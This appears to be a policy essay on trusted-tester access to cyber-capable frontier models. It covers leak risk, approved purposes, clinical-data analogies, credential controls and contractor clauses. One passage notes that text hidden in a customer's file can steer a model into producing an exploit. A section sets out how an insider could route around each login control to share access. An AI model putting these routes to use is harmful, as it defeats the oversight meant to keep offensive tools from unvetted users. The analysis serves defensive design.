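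The independence assumption ignores shared causes of leaks. Partners may use the same cloud service, login software or contractor, and one break-in there could expose many of them together. Suppose that, on top of the individual risks, a shared tool has a 2% yearly chance of a failure that exposes everyone. With 50 partners, the chance of at least one leak rises only from 22% to 24%, but there is now a 2% chance that all 50 leak at once, and admitting fewer partners would not reduce that chance. If shared causes accounted for all the risk, partners would all leak together or not at all, and the yearly chance of a leak would be 0.5% whether there were 50 partners or 200.

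The calculation also treats partners as identical. A company with five users and few administrators is presumably safer than one with 75 users. If 200 partners had 25 users each, 5,000 people would have access to the model. The calculation also leaves out the developer's own vendors, although the reported Mythos leak came through one, and it counts a leak to curious hobbyists the same as a leak to a foreign intelligence service. To judge whether its circle is too large, a developer would need to estimate those differences, not just count partners.

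#### Whether partners fix flaws in time

Glasswing's partners have found flaws, but repairing them has been the bottleneck. On 8 October, six months after Glasswing opened, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that "we haven’t yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk". This admission is strong evidence because Anthropic had a strong incentive to present its program as a success. It also came just as Epoch AI's estimated lag would have run out for Mythos Preview.

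However, well-staffed projects can evidently handle a large number of flaw reports. Johnson says that OpenAI used GPT-6 to find at least 81 new flaws in the Firefox browser and to build exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. The owners had patched all of these flaws by the November announcement, although a patch protects only the users who install it.

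A patch can help attackers, because open-source projects often publish the corrected code before the update reaches users, and the correction reveals where the flaw was. In work published on 29 October, Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn such Firefox fixes into working one-click attacks for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. An attacker who does this doesn't need a model as good as Mythos, because the defender's model has already found the flaw. The attacker only has to exploit it in the days or weeks before the update arrives.

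This makes the last two premises the weakest. A six-month lead may be plenty for a browser maker that can quickly update most of its users' software, but it is short for a power company whose equipment can't easily be taken out of service. A small circle of partners therefore helps most when its members can fix and distribute their own software. This suggests choosing early partners for how quickly they can make fixes as well as for how many people an attack would harm.

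The partners' lead is still useful because without it, attackers and defenders would get each new model on the same day, and the partners would have had less time to make repairs. But the benefit of excluding others shrinks as open-weight models catch up, while the disadvantage to those excluded continues.

### The case for wider access

OpenAI draws a different conclusion from the same shrinking lead. It argued in August that attackers will increasingly run fast, automated operations, and that trusted defenders everywhere need the best models before this happens at scale. "Democratizing cyber defense" is also the first pillar of OpenAI's cybersecurity action plan. The underlying idea is that a few dozen partners can't defend all the software spread across millions of organisations.

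Small defenders, who use the public models with the standard filters on, have a more specific complaint about refusals. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many had met high refusal rates across the leading models. An attacker can avoid that problem by downloading an open-weight model. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber tasks in a test by the nonprofit SaferAI. So a hospital's security team may have to choose between a better model that won't help and a weaker one that will, while its attackers don't face that choice.

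Anthropic accepts much of this. It wrote in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. At the illustrative leak rate of 0.5% a year, 100,000 grants would produce about 500 leaks each year. Vetting could not plausibly make that number small, so access on this scale is defensible only if a typical leak does little damage. This is the best argument for tiers. A developer can give many people a version that keeps more of the safeguards on, such as Defense Access or Daybreak Blue, and reserve the most permissive versions for a few.

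Many small defenders also need help other than direct access. A water utility with one security employee has little use for a model that writes exploits, but it needs working patches and someone to install them. Anthropic and OpenAI have begun to pay for this kind of help. Anthropic now scans open-source projects for free on request and sends engineers to some operators of critical infrastructure. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* commits $1 billion to subsidised access, training and technical support for essential services. Security vendors can also put OpenAI's cyber models into their own products and services through a partner program, according to OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands*, so customers can benefit without being granted access themselves.

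Those measures help less with small testers, who need the model itself. A two-person penetration-testing firm can qualify for Red Team Access if both people have certifications and the business is a year old. A consultant working under their own name can't, however skilled, because Anthropic limits individuals to Defense Access and OpenAI limits new individual applicants to Blue. These limits are easy to defend because a lone applicant has no employer to supervise them or colleagues to notice misuse. But independent researchers find many of the flaws that companies miss, and the limits leave them with less capable tools than the firms they compete with.

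## What testers may do: approved purposes and the example of clinical trial data

A partner's approved purpose is the work that the developer has agreed this particular partner may do with the model. For a penetration-testing firm admitted to Anthropic's Red Team Access, that purpose by default covers only the firm's own security work. The firm needs a second approval from Anthropic to use the model on its clients' systems, even though testing clients is most of what such a firm does.

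An approved purpose is separate from the developer's usage policy, which binds everyone who uses its models. Anthropic's policy applies in full at every tier, and no tester may use the model for extortion, denial-of-service attacks or the mass destruction of data. Only a system's owner can authorise someone to test it, and OpenAI tells Daybreak customers that their approval doesn't authorise them to test other people's systems.

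Both developers' policies require the owner's consent for security testing, but a tester who has that consent and follows the policy can still break the program's rules. For example, a firm that tests a client's network with the client's written consent is doing lawful, authorised work, but that work is outside the firm's approved purpose if the developer approved the firm only for internal use.

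### Purpose in the terms

Anthropic divides permitted work by who it is for and who controls the model:

| Type of use | Who directs the model | What customers receive | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | The partner's own team | Nothing | Included in every tier |
| Managed service | The partner's staff | Finished work that the staff have reviewed | Open to applications |
| Constrained product | The partner's software | Results, but no raw model output | Open to applications, at Defense Access only |
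| Unconstrained product | Possibly the customer | Possibly raw output | Not yet available |

The label "internal" is slightly misleading, since it includes bug bounty research that testers do independently on somebody else's product. That research counts as internal because the testers aren't doing it for a client.

Each service or product needs its own approval, and Anthropic aims to decide in about a week. For a managed service, the partner explains who operates the model and what customers get, and names a company officer who takes responsibility. Anthropic can remove a partner that serves customers without approval. A constrained product must also keep data retention on.

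The distinction between the two kinds of product depends on whether the customer can steer the model. A button that scans a customer's code is permitted, but a chat box isn't. A customer who supplies the code still has some influence, because the model can treat text hidden in a file as an instruction. The partner therefore has to design the product so that such text can't produce an exploit.

OpenAI's ban on customer-facing use also stops ordinary Daybreak customers from reselling access, passing other people's requests through it or embedding it in a product. OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* defines internal-only use as work by the customer's own authorised team, which excludes security services that the customer sells. OpenAI's *Daybreak Defense Network* describes two routes through its partner program, both much like Anthropic's. Partners can build the model into a product with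 limited functions and curated outputs, or offer a managed service in which their trained staff stay "hands-on-keyboard". Both companies therefore follow the same basic rule that a partner's customers may benefit from the model but may not operate it.

### Purpose in the software

Developers also use software to enforce part of the approved purpose. In Anthropic's console, an administrator assigns the grant to particular workspaces, and it affects only traffic from those workspaces, according to Anthropic's *Assign a program to workspaces in Claude Console*. The cyber program excludes the default workspace, where a company's ordinary traffic may run. A software company can therefore assign the grant to its security team's workspace and keep the usual safeguards on in a separate workspace for its customer-facing product.

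OpenAI has moved towards the same design. In June, it told customers to reserve a whole organisation or workspace for internal security work. By late 2026, customers with the newer controls could switch Daybreak on for a single project instead. Only an owner of the customer's API organisation can do this, and the default project isn't eligible. This is more convenient, but changing one setting could now apply the reduced safeguards to a company's public traffic. OpenAI warns that enabling Daybreak for a project doesn't make customer-facing use acceptable.

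Reduced refusals are also off by default. In OpenAI's coding app, Codex, an approved user turns them on with a toggle before making a request. A program calling GPT-6.1 Terra has to specify the Daybreak tier in the request; otherwise, the model keeps its standard safeguards. This default prevents accidents, such as an approved engineer's everyday coding assistant running with fewer refusals than it should. It does little against deliberate misuse because anyone with the right access can turn on the toggle.

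These settings all control where a request comes from, but they can't establish whose code it contains or who will read the answer, so the partner has to enforce that part of the approved purpose itself. Anthropic's Team plans can't even separate requests by source, so Anthropic tells companies on those plans not to serve customers from the same organisation unless it has approved the service.

### Three hard cases

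**A security firm works on a client's code.** The client owns the code and has agreed to the work, so authorisation isn't a problem. At Anthropic the firm needs a tier and, usually, approval for a managed service. OpenAI's rules seem to conflict. They allow customers to test systems they don't own if they have explicit authorisation, but their definition of internal-only use excludes security services sold to others. The stricter reading, which excludes the firm, is probably right, since OpenAI has a separate partner program for such firms.

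If an approved bank hires an outside penetration tester, it can authorise an attack on its own systems but can't share its own access with the tester. The testing firm has to apply for itself. Anthropic requires it to have Red Team Access, approval for a managed service and the bank's consent to the test. Anthropic's targets for the two approvals are two weeks and one week, so the firm would wait about three weeks, but Anthropic says that Red Team reviews are currently taking longer. To avoid the wait, the bank could give the tester a bank email address and a seat in its workspace. This would break Anthropic's rules, but Anthropic's software might not distinguish the tester from an employee.

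Suppose an engineer pastes a finding into a shared ticket that several hundred colleagues and a few outside suppliers can read, and the finding includes a working exploit for an unrepaired flaw. No customer has prompted the model, so the rules on external use don't clearly apply. The workspace settings don't help, because the text has left the workspace. OpenAI's onboarding guide suggests testing a new account by asking the model to write an exploit for a publicly known flaw and document it in a README, the file that introduces a code project. That exploit does little harm because the flaw is already public, but a team could easily handle a new flaw in the same way.

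Confidentiality terms could cover the ticket, but strict terms also hinder repairs. Glasswing partners initially couldn't share their findings outside the program. Anthropic said there had never been a specific Glasswing non-disclosure agreement, but partners had asked for confidentiality protections and their agreements included them. In May, it changed those terms to let partners share findings, tools and code more widely, according to Security Boulevard's *Anthropic Allows Glasswing Partners to Share Mythos-Based Findings* (2026). Permitted recipients include regulators, open-source maintainers and the press, under the usual norms of responsible disclosure, according to The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme*.

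The change was sensible because the organisation that finds a flaw often can't repair it. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 findings to the maintainers of 281 open-source projects, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. A rule that kept findings inside the program would have left those flaws open. A better rule for the ticket would let whoever has to fix the flaw read its description, and keep the exploit where fewer people can read it.

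### How researchers get clinical trial data

Medical researchers have dealt with a similar problem for more than a decade. Drug companies hold a record for each patient in their trials, and outside researchers can use these records to check old results or answer new questions. But publishing the records would put patients' privacy at risk, so several services give researchers access for a stated purpose. Vivli, a US nonprofit, lists 8,711 studies from 59 contributors. ClinicalStudyDataRequest.com, or CSDR, handles requests for a group of drug companies and other funders, and Yale University runs the YODA Project.

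#### Proposal and review

A researcher first submits a plan describing the question, the analysis, the team and the studies whose data they need. At Vivli, staff check that the form is complete and that the team includes a qualified statistician. The company that contributed the data then checks whether it can meet the request, and an independent panel judges the proposal's merits, although requests for some studies skip one or more of these steps.

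Under CSDR's *Independent Review Panel Charter*, a panel of a chair and three members must decide whether a request is appropriate before the researcher gets any data. A researcher whose request is rejected gets reasons but can't appeal. Some requests fail because of their purpose, regardless of scientific quality. The YODA Project, for example, refuses requests for data to use in litigation or for commercial interests, according to Yale School of Public Health's *Yale University Open Data Access (YODA)*.

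The panel's independence protects researchers as well as patients, because a drug company might prefer not to help someone re-examine its best-selling product. If Pfizer rejects a request on scientific merit, an independent panel makes the final decision, according to Pfizer's *Data requests*.

#### The agreement

The researcher's institution then signs a data use agreement. In the standard version published by Vivli (2025), the approved research plan is an exhibit to the contract, and the institution promises to use the data only for the analysis in that plan. Nobody may share a login, and the institution may share the data with an outside contractor only if the plan names the contractor and the contractor has accepted terms at least as strict.

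Vivli doesn't negotiate these terms. Team members from a second institution need their own agreement, and everyone who wants access must complete training. The institution's signature matters because a university has more to lose than one researcher and can discipline its staff.

#### The workspace and the exit check

According to Vivli's *How to Access Data for Analysis and Publication Process* (2026), researchers do most of their work on a remote computer that Vivli provides, with statistical software already installed. Only the lead researcher can start it, and two people can use it at once. If the team wants software that wasn't in its request, Vivli asks the data contributors to agree.

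Researchers may export summaries such as averages and graphs, as well as code they wrote, but not rows about individual patients. They must first submit the files for review, which takes five to seven business days. The software automatically rejects some file types that can hold whole datasets, even when they are inside a zip file.

The exit check can't stop a researcher from photographing the screen, so a contract has to prohibit it. CSDR's standard contract bars researchers from downloading, printing or photographing the data. Some Vivli studies can also be downloaded, and Vivli later asks for evidence that the researcher has destroyed the copy. This protection is weaker because nobody can prove that no other copy exists.

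#### Publication and sanctions

Access normally lasts a year, and Vivli removes the team on the expiry date unless it has an extension. Researchers must send Vivli any paper at least 30 days before submitting it to a journal. The contributing companies can comment on the science, but they can only require the removal of their confidential information. Vivli also publishes a summary of each research plan, so anyone can later compare what a team promised with what it published.

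If an institution breaks the agreement, Vivli can end it immediately and demand that the institution return or destroy the data. A team that doesn't meet its obligations can't make another request until it corrects the failure.

#### How many requests succeed, and how long they take

By 1 October 2026, researchers had submitted 2,233 requests to Vivli, of which 1,054 had been approved, 281 denied and 865 withdrawn (Vivli, 2026). These categories overlap, but about one in five of the requests with a decision were denied. At CSDR, the panel had approved 484 proposals by spring 2024, while 91, or about one in six, had been rejected or sent back for resubmission (CSDR, *Metrics*, 2024).

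The process is slow. For proposals submitted to CSDR in 2021, the initial checks took an average of two months, the panel review one month and the agreement 1.4 months. The average time from submission to access was 5.5 months, though CSDR calculated this from only four cases. A security team dealing with a live attack couldn't wait five months, but the independent review accounts for only a small part of that delay.

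### When approved researchers break the rules

Incidents at two large health databases show how these controls fail. In April 2026, somebody warned UK Biobank, which holds health data on British volunteers, that its participants' records were for sale on a Chinese shopping site. The organisation found three listings, all linked to projects it had approved. The records didn't include names or addresses, and UK Biobank believes that nobody bought them.

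UK Biobank's oversight committee (2026) reported that two of the three cases involved people who weren't registered on the project and used a registered researcher's login. One was a postgraduate student and the other a temporary employee. The third involved collaborating hospitals that UK Biobank had approved. The institutions had all signed contracts forbidding what happened, and UK Biobank has since banned them.

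UK Biobank already required most researchers to work on its own platform. But they could download their results, and nobody checked whether those files contained participants' records. UK Biobank first responded by limiting the size of exported files and monitoring exports daily, chief executive Rory Collins told volunteers in *A message to our participants*. By June, it had decided to keep the platform closed until it could check outputs, probably by hand at first. It planned an automatic system for early 2027.

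Those checks would make large thefts much harder, but a determined user could still disguise records as results. UK Biobank believes the people involved in this incident altered the data before exporting them, so the committee was too confident in concluding that such an incident "should no longer be possible" once the checks exist. The checks also can't protect data that researchers downloaded before the platform became the default in mid-2024. UK Biobank plans to seek confirmation that researchers have deleted those copies and to audit some of them.

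A researcher with valid access to data from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) misstated his purpose. *Genetic Data From Over 20,000 U.S. Children Misused for ‘Race Science’* (McIntire, 2026) reports that Bryan Pesta, then a professor at Cleveland State University, told the NIH in 2018 that he wanted to study differences between men and women. A collaborator had called this "a sneaky way" to get data for studying intelligence and race, a purpose the group thought the NIH would reject. Pesta denies misleading the agency.

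The group published a paper on race and intelligence the following year, and a month later the NIH ordered Pesta to stop. Yet the agency approved his request for a second set of children's data while still investigating him. In 2021, it suspended his access for three years, its most severe penalty until then. Pesta said he had destroyed the data but couldn't be sure whether a collaborator had copied them. Members of the group kept publishing papers that cited the second dataset.

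McIntire found at least 63 cases since 2007 in which NIH genetic data went to the wrong people, was used for an unapproved purpose or became vulnerable to theft. The NIH approved more than 92,000 requests in the same period, so the known rate is below one in a thousand. The true rate may be much higher, since a federal watchdog reported in 2025 that the agency lacked the resources to monitor all the downloads properly and might be missing violations. The NIH has since added training and a knowledge test for users of the second dataset, but neither would stop someone from knowingly breaking the rules.

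### What a trusted-tester program could borrow

Independent review of purpose would transfer fairly well from clinical trial data to trusted-tester programs. Anthropic and OpenAI currently judge most applications themselves, although they earn money from the customers they admit and could have commercial reasons to refuse a rival. A panel with no stake in the decision would make approvals and refusals more credible.

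The panel wouldn't catch every applicant who lies, as the NIH case shows, but requiring a written plan would help more reliably. Anthropic asks applicants to describe their team's security work, whereas a Vivli plan specifies the data, the analysis and any outside helpers. A comparable plan for a red team would list the systems it expects to test, who owns them, and who will receive the results. If the team later attacked a different system, the developer could point to the specific promise it broke.

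Reviewing every test would take too long, so a panel could approve a year's program of work and leave individual tests to the system owners. Panel review would be most useful for the most permissive tiers, where there are fewer applicants and a mistake would do more harm. Defenders responding to an attack could keep using the faster tiers.

The NIH noticed Pesta's change of purpose after he published a paper. Clinical researchers generally have to publish, but security testers often can't. Anthropic's *Glasswing initial update* explains that describing partners' findings in full would endanger users until they had installed the fixes. Outsiders therefore can't compare a tester's results with its approved purpose, at least for some time. A developer that wants to check has to do so privately, using its own records or a confidential report from the partner.

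A workspace that limits what users can export would also help, but only for some jobs. A partner could put a copy of its source code into such a workspace, let the model search for flaws, and build exploits there against a test version of the software. Anthropic already requires partners in its upper tiers to attest that they control outbound network connections. These controls can restrict which computers the model's tools reach, but they don't necessarily stop a tester from copying an exploit into an email.

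The clinical exit check is the hardest part to transfer to model testing. Vivli's reviewers know what must stay inside because the patient records existed before the researcher arrived. A model's outputs are new, so reviewers would have no original file to compare them with. UK Biobank's limit on file sizes wouldn't help much either, since an exploit can be a few lines long.

The number of outputs is another problem. Checking the 10,000 serious flaws that Glasswing partners found in the program's first months would take 5,000 hours at half an hour each, or more than two years of full-time work for one person. Users would remain exposed to the flaws during any delay. A clinical researcher can publish an average without releasing patient records, but a software maintainer needs the details of a flaw to repair it and may want a working exploit as proof.

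Managed services already include a kind of exit check, because Anthropic requires the partner's staff to review whatever the customer receives. But those reviewers work for the company selling the service, whereas Vivli's reviewers don't work for the researcher. An independent reviewer could do a narrower job, such as approving the release of working exploits, while patches and flaw reports go out without delay.

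Even this compromise is getting weaker, because attackers can now use open-weight models to rebuild some exploits from published patches. In those cases, keeping the original exploit in a closed workspace gives defenders only a little more time.

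## Credentials: tying access to one person, device or program

An approved purpose limits only the people who agreed to it, so a developer also needs to know that those people are the ones sending the requests. It relies on credentials for this. A credential is whatever a person or program presents to prove its identity, such as a password, a hardware key or an API key. Credential sharing means using a credential that belongs to someone else, and it takes several forms:

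- A colleague borrows a login, perhaps because the company has run out of seats.
- A team stores one API key where all its engineers and programs can use it.
- A tester passes access to friends, as reportedly happened with Mythos Preview.
- A thief copies a key from a laptop, a log file or a public code repository.

Theft isn't sharing in the ordinary sense, but it looks the same to the developer, which receives a valid credential from the wrong person.

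### Why a contract ban does little

An undated edition of OpenAI's *Business Terms* forbids customers from sharing one person's login among several users, giving credentials to third parties, or selling or transferring API keys to them. The terms don't seem to prohibit a team inside one company from sharing a key, and they don't bind someone who steals one and never agreed to them.

An API key is a bearer credential, meaning that it works for anyone who holds it. OpenAI's servers can tell that a key is valid, but the key alone doesn't show who sent it. A ban on sharing keys therefore matters mostly after someone has discovered a violation.

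It still has some use. The same terms make the customer responsible for everything that happens under its account and require it to report unauthorised use promptly, which gives a company's administrators a reason to install technical controls. The terms have less influence on an employee who wants to do a friend a favour and has probably never read them.

### How phishing-resistant login works

In phishing, an attacker lures somebody to a fake login page and collects what they type. A six-digit code sent by text message is weak protection, because the attacker can collect the code on the same page and use it immediately. A tester can also easily share a code by reading it to a friend over the phone.

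A hardware key or passkey gives the user nothing to read out. It works as follows:

1. When the user enrols, the key creates a pair of linked numbers for that one site. The private number stays in the key, and the site stores the public one.
2. At each login, the site sends a challenge, which is a fresh random number.
3. The browser tells the key which site is asking.
4. The user approves the login, usually by touching the key or entering a PIN. The key then uses its private number to sign the challenge and the site's identity together.
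5. The site checks the signature with the public number and confirms that the signature was made for its own address.

A fake site gets nothing useful, because the key has no private number for the fake address. An attacker can't reuse a recorded signature either, since the next challenge will be different.

A passkey can also be stored in software. Many password managers copy passkeys between a user's devices, and some let the user share one with another person. Yubico's *OpenAI mandates hardware-backed passkeys for Trusted Access Cyber members* states that credentials in hardware "cannot be copied or synced". Yubico has an interest in saying this because it sells hardware keys, but the difference is real. Both kinds of passkey resist fake sites, but only the hardware kind stops a tester from sending a friend a copy.

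Even a hardware key protects only the login. Afterwards, the site gives the browser a session token so the user doesn't have to log in for every click, and malware on the computer may be able to steal that token. An API key bypasses the login page, so a company with excellent login security can still leak a key through a configuration file.

### OpenAI's login rules

From 1 June 2026, OpenAI required individual members of Trusted Access for Cyber to use its hardened login, Advanced Account Security, to access its most capable and permissive models. Organisations could instead attest that they used phishing-resistant single sign-on, which gives staff one company login for many services.

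OpenAI's *Advanced Account Security* explains that the setting requires a passkey or hardware key and disables passwords. It also disables account recovery by email and text message, because an attacker who controls a user's email could otherwise reset the login and get in without the key. A user can later turn the setting off, which OpenAI says restores passwords and email recovery. The June rule therefore works only if OpenAI keeps checking the setting after a member enrols.

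The rule soon became stricter. When the setting launched, users could choose a software passkey, according to Help Net Security's *ChatGPT advanced account security adds passkeys and hardware keys*. *OpenAI imposes passkey rule for high-risk ChatGPT users* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that by 16 July, members of the program had to use hardware-backed passkeys to log in to ChatGPT.

Attestation makes sense for a large company that already manages its own logins, but the company could attest honestly and later exempt an executive who keeps losing the key.

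### How workload identity federation works

An unattended program has no one to touch a hardware key, so companies have usually given it an API key to store. In June, Anthropic made an alternative available to all its API customers, described in *Secure access to the Claude Platform with Workload Identity Federation* (Anthropic, 2026). The program proves its identity with a signed statement from a service the company already uses, such as Google Cloud or GitHub, and receives a short-lived token.

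An administrator first makes three settings, according to Anthropic's *Workload Identity Federation*. They register the identity provider, which is the service that vouches for the company's programs. They create a service account, a named identity for a program. Finally, they write a rule that says which statements from the provider allow a program to act as that account. Each login then goes like this:

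1. The identity provider gives the program a signed statement saying which program it is.
2. The program sends the statement to Anthropic and names the rule it wants to use.
3. Anthropic checks the signature against the provider's public keys, and the statement's details against the rule.
4. If both match, Anthropic returns a token that acts for the service account.
5. The program attaches the token to its requests and gets a new one before the old one expires.

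The customer's audit logs record each exchange and request under the service account's name. If ten programs share an API key, their requests can appear to come from a single program.

The customer can set a token to last between one minute and 24 hours. The default is an hour, although Anthropic's setup wizard suggests ten minutes. A second limit depends on how long the signed statement itself has left:

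token life = the smaller of (the rule's limit) and (2 × the statement's remaining life)

If the rule allows an hour but the statement expires in 10 minutes, the token lasts 20 minutes. A token always lasts at least one minute. By default, a statement that carries a serial number works only once, so a thief who copies a used one can't exchange it for a token.

Anyone who holds the token can use it until it expires, so a customer who chooses a 24-hour lifetime gives up much of the benefit. A loosely written rule can also let an attacker in. For example, a rule that accepts every program whose name starts with certain characters would accept one that an attacker manages to create with a matching name.

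Anthropic warns that federation is only as strong as the identity provider. Anyone who stole the provider's signing key could forge a statement for any program the provider vouches for, which would be worse than losing one API key. In September, NIST and CISA, the US standards and cybersecurity agencies, finalised guidance on protecting tokens from theft and forgery (Pogorelec, 2026, *NIST and CISA finalize playbook to stop token theft and forgery*). The guidance covers how agencies and cloud providers issue, verify and revoke tokens (Jadhav, 2026, *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems*).

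On balance, federation is a large improvement, because companies usually guard a signing key far better than the API keys their engineers paste into scripts. But a service account identifies only a program. If 20 engineers can start that program, the account's name doesn't show which of them did.

### Network addresses and devices

An address allowlist makes a credential work only from approved IP addresses. Anthropic's *Restrict access to Claude with IP allowlisting* describes a version in which the customer lists the addresses of its offices and its VPN, a service that routes remote employees' traffic through the customer's network. Anthropic then checks the address of every authenticated request and blocks any request from an address that isn't listed. This prevents a thief from using a stolen key on a home computer, but not from using it after breaking into the customer's network.

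OpenAI requires such an allowlist for API access to GPT-6 Cyber. Customers still call the model with an ordinary project API key, but OpenAI limits where the key works. Anthropic is instead replacing keys with tokens that soon expire. Ideally, a developer would do both, because an intruder can still do damage with a short-lived token in ten minutes, and an allowlist doesn't help against an intruder on the partner's own server. Anthropic's program page does not list an address allowlist among its requirements.

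A company can also limit logins to its own computers by putting a certificate on each one and having its login system refuse any computer without one. A stolen password then won't work on the thief's own laptop. This check usually happens at login, so it doesn't stop someone from using an API key copied to another machine.

Outbound network controls protect credentials mainly against malware that tries to send a stolen key to its operator. They can also block a relay, a program that collects strangers' prompts and submits them from inside the company. They work less well when the malware or relay uses a service the company allows, such as email.

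### Anthropic's current rules

Anthropic sets these requirements for each tier of the Cyber Verification Program:

| Tier | Login | API keys | Other controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access, before 15 December 2026 | Any multi-factor authentication | Replaced at least every seven days | None listed |
| Defense Access, from 15 December 2026 | Phishing-resistant | No static or long-lived keys | None listed |
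| Red Team Access | Phishing-resistant | Conflicting instructions | Company-domain accounts, organisation-controlled devices, outbound network controls, background checks |
| Specialized Access | Phishing-resistant, with single sign-on | Conflicting instructions | The Red Team controls, plus managed devices with malware protection |

Applicants for the two higher tiers must attest that they replace API keys at least every seven days. But the setup instructions for Anthropic's developer console, on the same page, require API keys to be turned off for those tiers, which would leave no keys to replace.

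The console instruction probably applies to customers who use the console, because Anthropic's software keeps a workspace inactive until it meets the tier's requirements. Anthropic's advice on login errors also mentions only single sign-on sessions and federated tokens, which fits a system without keys. The attestation might be an older minimum, or cover access through cloud companies, where the console settings may not apply. A partner should turn its keys off, which would also ensure that no old keys remain in use.

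Replacing keys every seven days limits a stolen copy to at most a week of use, but a team can still share each new key.

In October, Anthropic told existing members that they could keep using their current models under their existing terms. The new, stricter requirements apply as members move to newer models, so a partner may temporarily have strong controls on one model and weaker ones on another.

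Anthropic can check in its console whether a workspace allows API keys, but it has to rely on the attestation to know whether a partner ran a background check or whether a laptop belongs to the company.

### An employee who wants to let a friend in

The easiest way for an approved employee to give a friend access to the model is to send them an API key. An unrestricted key works immediately from anywhere. If the company replaces its keys weekly, the employee only has to send a new one each week. If the company disables API keys, the employee could copy a federated token instead, but if tokens expire after ten minutes, they would have to keep sending new ones or write a program to do so. An IP allowlist blocks both the key and the token when the friend tries to use them from home.

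The employee could instead share a login with the friend. If the login uses a password and a text-message code, the employee can read both out over the phone. Sharing a software passkey may take a little more effort, if the password manager allows it. A hardware key prevents both methods, but the employee can still lend the key. According to Help Net Security, OpenAI and Yubico offer a discounted bundle of two keys, one to leave in a laptop and one as a backup. If the employee lends the friend the backup and tells them the PIN, the friend can log in, because the key does not identify who is using it.

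A device check would then block the friend's own computer. The employee would have to lend a company laptop too, and the company's VPN might even make the friend's traffic come from an approved address. This is a weakness, but lending is much less dangerous than copying an API key, which an employee could post to a forum with a thousand members, because a laptop and a hardware key can be in only one place at a time.

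Getting the friend a separate seat is harder. On Anthropic's upper tiers, an administrator would have to add them. The friend would need a company account and a background check, and would have to be on the team named in the application. The employee would have to deceive the administrator or persuade them to join in.

The employee's last option is to type in questions that the friend sends by text message. None of the controls stops this, because the approved person is using the approved device at the approved address. The credential works as intended, but it can't show whether someone else thought of the request. Requiring a fingerprint before every prompt wouldn't help, since the employee would be there to provide it.

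Typing requests for a friend takes the employee's time, which limits how many people they can serve. That limit is weaker now that a single instruction can keep an AI agent working for hours. The stronger deterrent is that every request is tied to the employee's name. Someone who shares an API key can later claim it was stolen, but that excuse is much less believable when the requests came from their own desk and required their hardware key.

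### What the controls cost

Automated pipelines cause the most technical trouble. A company might scan every change to its code with hundreds of small jobs. When it replaces an API key, any job that still has the old one fails, and under Anthropic's interim rule this can happen every week. Federation removes the need to replace keys, but somebody has to set it up and write the rules. It also introduces new failures, such as when a job restarts and is refused because it presents a statement it has already used. A customer can turn off this single-use check, but Anthropic describes doing so as a last resort because it removes the protection from every rule that relies on the same identity provider.

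If Anthropic's software finds both an API key and a federated token, it uses the key. A team moving to federation can therefore set it up correctly but keep using an old key left in a settings file without noticing. The team has to remove the key from every program and then delete it in the console. Where the tier still permits keys, both methods work in parallel, so companies can move one program at a time.

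Buying equipment takes longer than changing settings. With a main key and a backup for each person, a full Red Team group of 75 needs 150 hardware keys. A testing firm whose staff use their own laptops may have to buy and manage company ones, and it has to arrange background checks. To set up an address allowlist on Claude's Enterprise plan, the only Claude plan that offers one, the customer collects its address ranges and sends them to Anthropic. If it leaves out an office, the people there can't log in. These requirements are reasonable for a firm that will use the model to write exploits, but they favour large companies that already have most of the equipment.

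Small open-source teams have the least to spend. In October, Anthropic acknowledged that the open-source community faced "severe resource shortages". Maintainers often work on personal laptops, with personal email addresses and no IT department. This setup rules out Red Team Access, which requires company accounts and devices, but not Defense Access. The December rule for that tier requires phishing-resistant login but doesn't specify hardware, so a free software passkey should be enough. Federation works with GitHub's automation service, which many open-source projects already use, and Anthropic offers a separate login command for people working on their own computers.

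Losing a key is a bigger problem for a volunteer than for an employee. A company's administrator can usually give an employee a replacement, but OpenAI's support staff can't recover an account that uses Advanced Account Security. A maintainer who loses both hardware keys and the recovery keys could be locked out permanently. Anthropic's free scanning service may be the better choice for maintainers who only want to know about their project's flaws, because they receive the results without holding a credential for the hazardous model.

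## Contractors and subcontractors: the example of classified work

A hardware key can show which approved account logged in, but not who employs the person using it. Many companies fill gaps in their security teams with temporary staff and buy specialist testing from other firms. AI developers also hire outside companies to evaluate their models. The agreement between a developer and a partner organisation doesn't automatically bind these workers or firms, because a contract generally creates duties only for the parties that sign it.

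### Who falls outside the contract

- **The developer's own vendors** work for the developer, for example by testing a model before its release. A partner's agreement has nothing to do with them, so the program's security rules don't apply unless the developer writes similar rules into the vendor's contract. The group that reportedly used Mythos Preview in April 2026 got in through a vendor.
- **A partner's contract staff** sit in the partner's team and follow its instructions, but a staffing firm pays them or they work for themselves. The partner has made promises to the developer about how its team will behave. The contract staff have made none, and they may not have signed the policies that bind the partner's employees.
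- **A partner's subcontractors** are separate companies that do part of the work with their own staff, laptops and networks. The partner can't inspect those laptops unless its contract with the subcontractor says so.

A flow-down clause closes this gap by copying duties from one contract into the next. If a developer requires a partner to use hardware keys and report incidents, the clause obliges the partner to include both duties, and the clause itself, in any subcontract that involves the model. Because the subcontract contains the clause, the subcontractor must do the same with any firm it hires.

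If a subcontractor leaves the duties out of its own contracts, the firms it hires are not bound by them, and the developer may not even know those firms exist. A good clause therefore also requires the partner to name its subcontractors and get the developer's consent before any of them uses the model.

Flow-down clauses in a partner's agreement don't cover the developer's own vendors, so the developer has to set those vendors' duties itself. It would make little sense to ask less of vendors than of partners, since vendors may see a model earlier. The California Cybersecurity Integration Center listed "vendor portals" among the risks of sharing such models. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have published its security terms for vendors, so outsiders can't tell whether they match the terms for partners.

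### What Anthropic and OpenAI require

Anthropic mostly avoids the subcontractor problem by telling outside testing firms to apply in their own name. This is better than flow-down in one respect, because Anthropic checks the firm directly and can remove it without removing its client. The disadvantage is the wait for a second review.

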